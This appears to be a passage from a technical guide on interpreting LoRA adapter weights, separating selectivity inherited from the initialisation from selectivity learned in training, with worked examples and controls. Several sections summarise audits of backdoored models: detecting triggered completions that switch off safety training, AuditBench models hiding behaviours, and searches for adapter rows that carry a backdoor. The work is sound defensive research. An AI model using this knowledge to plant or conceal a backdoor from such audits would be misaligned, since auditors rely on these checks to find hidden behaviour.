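An analyst who picks the highest-scoring trained rows and compares them with A0 on the same text will also overestimate the gain, because some of those rows will have scored well by luck. Picking rows on half the documents and measuring the gain on the other half avoids this.

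This comparison is still needed when new selectivity appears elsewhere in the model. In *From Behavior to Geometry*, Wang, He and Ling (2026) studied how LoRA changes a model that has to decide which meaning of a word a sentence uses. They found new discriminative directions in the middle layers, at the token positions that matter for the task. But B can create new directions in a model's representations even if A stays fixed, so the finding doesn't show that any adapter learned to read something new from its input.

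### 2. Measure how far A moved

The relative change is ‖A − A0‖/‖A0‖, which is 0.1 in the example. It is easily confused with the change in the norm of A, which can be small even when A has moved a good deal. If A moves by 0.32 of its initial norm in a direction orthogonal to A0, its norm grows by only 5%, but a typical row turns by about 18 degrees. Subedi and colleagues report that the norm of A stayed within 5% of its initial value for the first three epochs of their classification runs, and they take this as a sign that A moves slowly, but a movement of this size would also fit that result.

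A large change in norm is more informative. When Subedi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning tasks, the norm of A grew about sixfold in the first 48 steps, so the change was at least five times as long as A0. Their seeded entries started at about 0.0005 and the learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴, so three Adam steps could change an entry by as much as its initial size. Training can overwrite seeded directions, especially when the rows are short.

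Principal angles show whether training moved A out of its starting row space. Their cosines are the singular values of Q0Qᵀ, where the r rows of Q0 and of Q are orthonormal bases for the row spaces of A0 and A respectively. The mean of the squared cosines is the similarity score that Ban and Ji used.

M doesn't change the principal angles because it only recombines the rows, which leaves their span unchanged, but it can change the cosines between matching rows. For example, if A0 has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and A has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), both cosines have absolute value 0.71, even though both principal angles are zero. Ban and Ji avoid direct cosines for this reason.

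After the third epoch, PivotLoRA replaces the rows of A with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space, and changes B to keep the product BA the same to within one part in a million. Comparing A row by row before and after that step would wrongly suggest that the adapter had begun to respond to different input directions.

Without such a step, the two measures are useful together. Low cosines with small angles mean that training mixed the starting rows, while large angles mean that A now responds to directions outside the span of those rows.

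The individual angles are worth reporting as well as their average. At rank 16, one direction can turn by 90 degrees while the other 15 stay fixed, and the average squared cosine is still 0.94, even though that one direction may carry most of the update. Angles also don't measure how large A is along each direction. In the reasoning runs just described, A had an effective rank of about two or less by the third epoch, so most of its eight directions hardly mattered, but a principal-angle score would count all eight equally.

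### 3. Split the effective update

Let ΔA = A − A0 and ΔB = B − B0. Leaving out the factor α/r, the effective update splits into three terms:

BA − B0A0 = ΔB·A0 + B0·ΔA + ΔB·ΔA

The first term uses the starting read directions and changes what the adapter writes. The second uses the starting write directions and changes what the adapter reads. The third combines both changes. For the example, with ΔA = (0, 0.2) and ΔB = (0, 1)ᵀ:

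| Term | Value | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| ΔB·A0 | [[0, 0], [2, 0]] | 4 |
| B0·ΔA | [[0, 0.4], [0, 0]] | 0.16 |
| ΔB·ΔA | [[0, 0], [0, 0.2]] | 0.04 |

The whole update has a squared norm of 4.2, about 95% of which comes from the inherited read direction. Training mostly routed the existing mathematics reading to the second output.

That percentage describes the weights and can be wrong for a particular kind of input. On a date token with input (0, 3), the first term contributes nothing, and the other two change the output by (1.2, 0.6). The adapter's whole effect on that token comes from how training changed A. An analyst should also multiply each term by real inputs and compare the sizes separately for mathematics, dates and any other kind of input being studied.

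With ordinary LoRA or EVA, B0 is zero, so the middle term is also zero. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show that the first update therefore takes all its input directions from A0. Learned input directions can only enter at later steps.

The three terms are orthogonal in this example because their nonzero entries don't overlap, but in general they aren't. Suppose training had instead lengthened B to (3, 0)ᵀ and shortened A to (1.4, 0). The top-left entries of the three terms would be 2, −1.2 and −0.6, which add up to 0.2. Their squares add up to 5.8, although the update has a squared norm of only 0.04. Percentages of 5.8 would mean nothing here, so before calculating percentages it helps to check that the three squared norms add up to roughly that of the update.

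If they don't, a projection is safer. Let E be the effective update and P = A0ᵀ(A0A0ᵀ)⁻¹A0 the projection onto the row space of A0. EP and E(I − P) are always orthogonal, so ‖EP‖²/‖E‖² is the share of the update's squared norm that lies in that row space. This share is 95% in the main example and 100% in the cancelling one. The chance level is about 0.4% at rank 16 with 4,096 inputs.

The projection also works after a step like PivotLoRA's, whereas the three-term split requires A and A0 to use the same coordinates. But the projection counts all movement within the starting space as inherited, so it misses a row turning from one seeded direction to another. The row-by-row comparison in step 1 detects that change.

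### 4. Take the SVD of the effective update

Analysing the singular vectors of E instead of the rows of A avoids the ambiguity under M and excludes the pretrained component that a PiSSA adapter carries. In the example, BA has a single singular component, which reads mostly mathematics and writes mostly to the first output, as the base layer already did. Training added a connection to the second output, and the leading component of E writes almost entirely to that output.

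The SVD doesn't show where the input directions came from. The two components of E are:

| Singular value | Input direction | Share in the row space of A0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | (0.99, 0.10) | 99% |
| 0.40 | (−0.10, 0.99) | 1% |

The leading direction is nearly the same as the seeded row and is inherited through ΔB·A0. The second direction, which responds to dates, is almost entirely learned. An analyst who labels singular vectors should report the inherited share of each one next to its label. If A is frozen, this share is always 100%, because all updates stay in the subspace fixed by the initialisation, as *CARE-LoRA* (2026) explains.

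Auditors already use weight differences to look for hidden behaviour. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for two matrices in each layer, take the SVD of each difference, and keep the 20 leading output directions. They record how strongly the model's activations align with these directions on ordinary conversations, and flag any token whose alignment falls outside the usual range. They tested nine set-ups in which a secret trigger switches off a model's safety training. The method caught 93% to 100% of triggered completions in eight set-ups and 67% in the ninth, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. When they decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

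Zhong and Raghunathan use left singular vectors, which show what an update writes. Studying what an update reads requires the right singular vectors. Either kind of vector has to be checked against the base model before we can call it new. For example, 26 of the directions they labelled in Qwen 2.5 7B concerned emojis, and the model did use emojis in half of 50 suitable replies. But the base model's activations may already peak on emojis along some of those directions.

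A related audit involves keeping only the first singular component of each weight difference and asking the reduced model about its own habits. In tests on AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA-trained models that each hide one behaviour, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in 85–98% of attempts when the model had learned it from documents describing it, but in only 18–38% when the model had been trained on example conversations. The first component therefore often carries what an auditor is looking for, but not reliably. Because the audit tests behaviour, it would work equally well if the component's input direction came from A0.

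### 5. Retrain from other starts

A single run can't show what would have happened with a different A0, but three kinds of retraining can if each uses several random seeds and its own tuned learning rate.

Freezing A at A0 and training only B tests whether the adapter needed to move its read directions. If performance and behaviour stay the same, it didn't. The frozen-A results described earlier suggest this will be common, though A may still have learned something in the original run. If the frozen version does clearly worse, moving A contributed something, although the frozen adapter also has fewer trainable parameters.

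Another run should start from a random A, with rows of the same lengths as the seeded ones, and train it as usual. If s_max rises from its chance level to about the level in the seeded run, training on this task can produce the selectivity without seeding. Learning is then plausible in the seeded run too, but the comparison in step 1 is still needed to measure how much took place there. If the random start performs just as well and its A stays unselective, the task doesn't need a selective A. If it performs worse, the seeded directions probably helped.

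Subedi and colleagues ran a control of this kind, and it shows why matching matters. With 64 training examples, they gave a random A the same unequal learning rates as their activation seed:

| Start of A, BERT-base | AG News | SST-2 (film reviews) | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation seed, without the later change of rows | 0.751 | 0.769 | 0.268 |
| Random, same learning rates | 0.444 | 0.571 | 0.028 |
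| Ordinary LoRA | 0.640 | 0.652 | 0.163 |

They conclude that the gain comes from the seed's directions. But the random control did worse than ordinary LoRA, which also starts from a random A, so the control's special learning rates must have hurt it. They drew the control's A as in ordinary LoRA, which in their classification code makes it about 70 times as long as the seed. Long rows in A work badly with high learning rates for B. The seed's lead of about 11 points over ordinary LoRA is a better estimate of its benefit, though those two runs also differ in the length of A's rows and in learning rate.

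The complete PivotLoRA method's average lead over LoRA shrank as training data increased, from 6.9 points with up to 64 examples to 3.2 points with 128 or 256 and 0.4 points with the full training sets. A control run on a small sample may therefore overstate how much the seed matters in an adapter trained on plenty of data.

One control is to train a second adapter from a seed taken from the wrong source, which depends on the method. For LoRA-GA, the analyst can shuffle the labels while computing the seed and restore them for training. For EVA on a classification task, shuffling the labels would leave the seed unchanged, so it has to come from unrelated text. For PiSSA, the nearest equivalent is random directions with the same row lengths. If the right and wrong seeds lead to the same selective direction, training moves A towards it. If each adapter instead keeps the selectivity of its own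 seed, that selectivity came from the initialisation.

Another useful control is to train on shuffled labels with the correct seed. If selectivity also rises in that run, the rise can't come from learning the task. It may just reflect a drift towards inputs that are large or common.

### 6. Test whether the model uses the row

The quickest causal test replaces the trained A with A0 and keeps the trained B and the frozen weight, so the update becomes ΔB·A0. In the example, the trained layer gives (12.4, 7.2) for the input (3, 1) and the swapped layer gives (12, 7), so the swap hardly affects that token. On date tokens, it removes the update completely. A behaviour that survives the swap doesn't depend on the movement of A. If the behaviour disappears, that may be because B adjusted to the trained A, so the retraining run with A frozen is the fairer test.

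Setting a single PiSSA row to zero removes part of the pretrained layer as well as what training added. Restoring the row and its matching column of B to their starting values removes only what training added. For ordinary LoRA, the two operations give the same output because B starts at zero.

The effect of any deletion then needs to be compared with the effect of deleting random sets of the same size. Masiak and colleagues did this for the backdoor described earlier. Using 1,000 triggered prompts, they looked for sets of rows where deleting the set stopped the backdoor on every prompt and keeping only the set preserved it to within two standard errors. They compared ordinary LoRA with TopKLoRA, their design in which only the strongest few rows act on each token. The table shows the size of the sets they found, and how often the backdoor still worked after they deleted a random set of that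 size (medians over five runs).

| Model and adapted layers | LoRA: set size | LoRA: backdoor after random deletion | TopKLoRA: set size | TopKLoRA: backdoor after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, one layer | 89% | 0% | 22% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2b, nine layers | 69% | 0% | 7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2b, all layers | 41% | 80% | 3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 97% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
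| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 91% | 0% | 23% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

The ordinary LoRA sets were mostly no more specific than random ones, largely because deleting a random 89% of an adapter will stop almost anything it does. Rows in ordinary adapters may still have special roles, but a claim about such a row needs a much smaller set than these. When a set only had to stop the backdoor, and not also preserve it, it took 21–39% of the rows in ordinary LoRA and 1–7% in TopKLoRA.

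The sets also weren't unique. On the single-layer Gemma adapters, Masiak and colleagues repeated the search with the rows in random order and measured the overlap between the old and new sets, where identical sets score 1. The overlap was 0.31 for ordinary LoRA, against 0.26 by chance, and 0.14 for TopKLoRA, against 0.03 by chance. A row can therefore belong to a necessary and sufficient set even if another row could take its place.

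The search was validated on runs with a known answer, in which the backdoor examples could update only the first eight rows of each adapter (12.5% of the total). The search returned sets that lay 98% within those rows, compared with 11% for adapters trained without the restriction. An analyst could check steps 1 to 4 the same way, by training an adapter in which only a few known rows can be updated.

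Random controls matter just as much for singular components. In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate how strongly the loss depends on each component of a trained LoRA update, then strengthen the important ones and weaken the rest. Their control applies changes of the same sizes to randomly chosen components. Across eight model and task combinations, the random control did better than the selection rule it was matched to in four and tied in two. It also beat the unedited adapter in five, by small margins. An improvement after editing components is therefore weak evidence that they were well chosen.

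Deleting a component removes both its selective response and any constant contribution it makes to the layer, so these deletions don't test selectivity alone. To separate the two, the analyst can replace the component's activation vᵢ·x with its average over ordinary text, which makes its contribution the same on every token. If the behaviour survives, the model wasn't relying on how the activation differs between mathematics and other text, even if the component has a clear label.

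### Inherited does not mean unused

A defender of the original interpretation can reply that B makes an unchanged A important. The second output of the example layer did not depend on the first coordinate before training, but depends strongly on it afterwards. Someone monitoring the model needs to know that mathematics now triggers something new, whether or not the detector existed before training.

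The results for PivotLoRA support the reply. Subedi and colleagues show that, under some strong assumptions about the classes, the squared size of B's first gradient is proportional to the class difference that A0 captures, so B gets a larger first gradient when A0 already separates the classes. Across seven tasks, PivotLoRA's gain over LoRA rose with ρ (correlation 0.93), from 1.8 points on RTE (ρ = 0.29) to 19.4 on AG News (ρ = 0.84). The inherited selectivity was probably part of why the adapters worked.

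B can combine rows of A0 into a reading more selective than any single row. Suppose A is frozen with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), mathematics raises the first coordinate by 3, and the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 8. The rows have gaps of 1 and 0. If B gives them opposite columns, the update reads their difference, (1, 0), which has a gap of 3. Training produced that combination, although A0 already contained the rows needed to form it.

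The reply is right about use, so an analyst should claim that training connected an existing mathematics signal to a new output. That is a finding about fine-tuning, but claiming that the adapter learned to detect mathematics would require evidence that A or its row space became more selective.

### From result to claim

| Result | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| A is selective, and nobody tested A0 | The adapter has a selective read direction of unknown origin |
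| A0 and A are equally selective on new text | The selectivity is inherited, and B may have learned to use it |
| A is more selective than A0 on new text | Training added the difference |
| Row cosines are low but principal angles are small | Training mixed the starting rows without leaving their space |
| Most of the effective update lies in the row space of A0 | Training mainly changed what the adapter does with inherited readings |
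| A leading right singular vector of the update is selective and lies mostly outside that space | Training added a selective read direction, and the update gives it substantial weight |
| Training with A frozen at A0 works equally well | The result doesn't require A to move |
| Random or unrelated starts converge on the same selective direction | Training on this task tends to produce that direction |
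| Removing a small set of rows stops the behaviour, and random sets of equal size don't | The behaviour depends on those rows, whatever their origin |
| Replacing a component's activation with its average stops the behaviour | The model uses the variation in that activation, whether inherited or learned |
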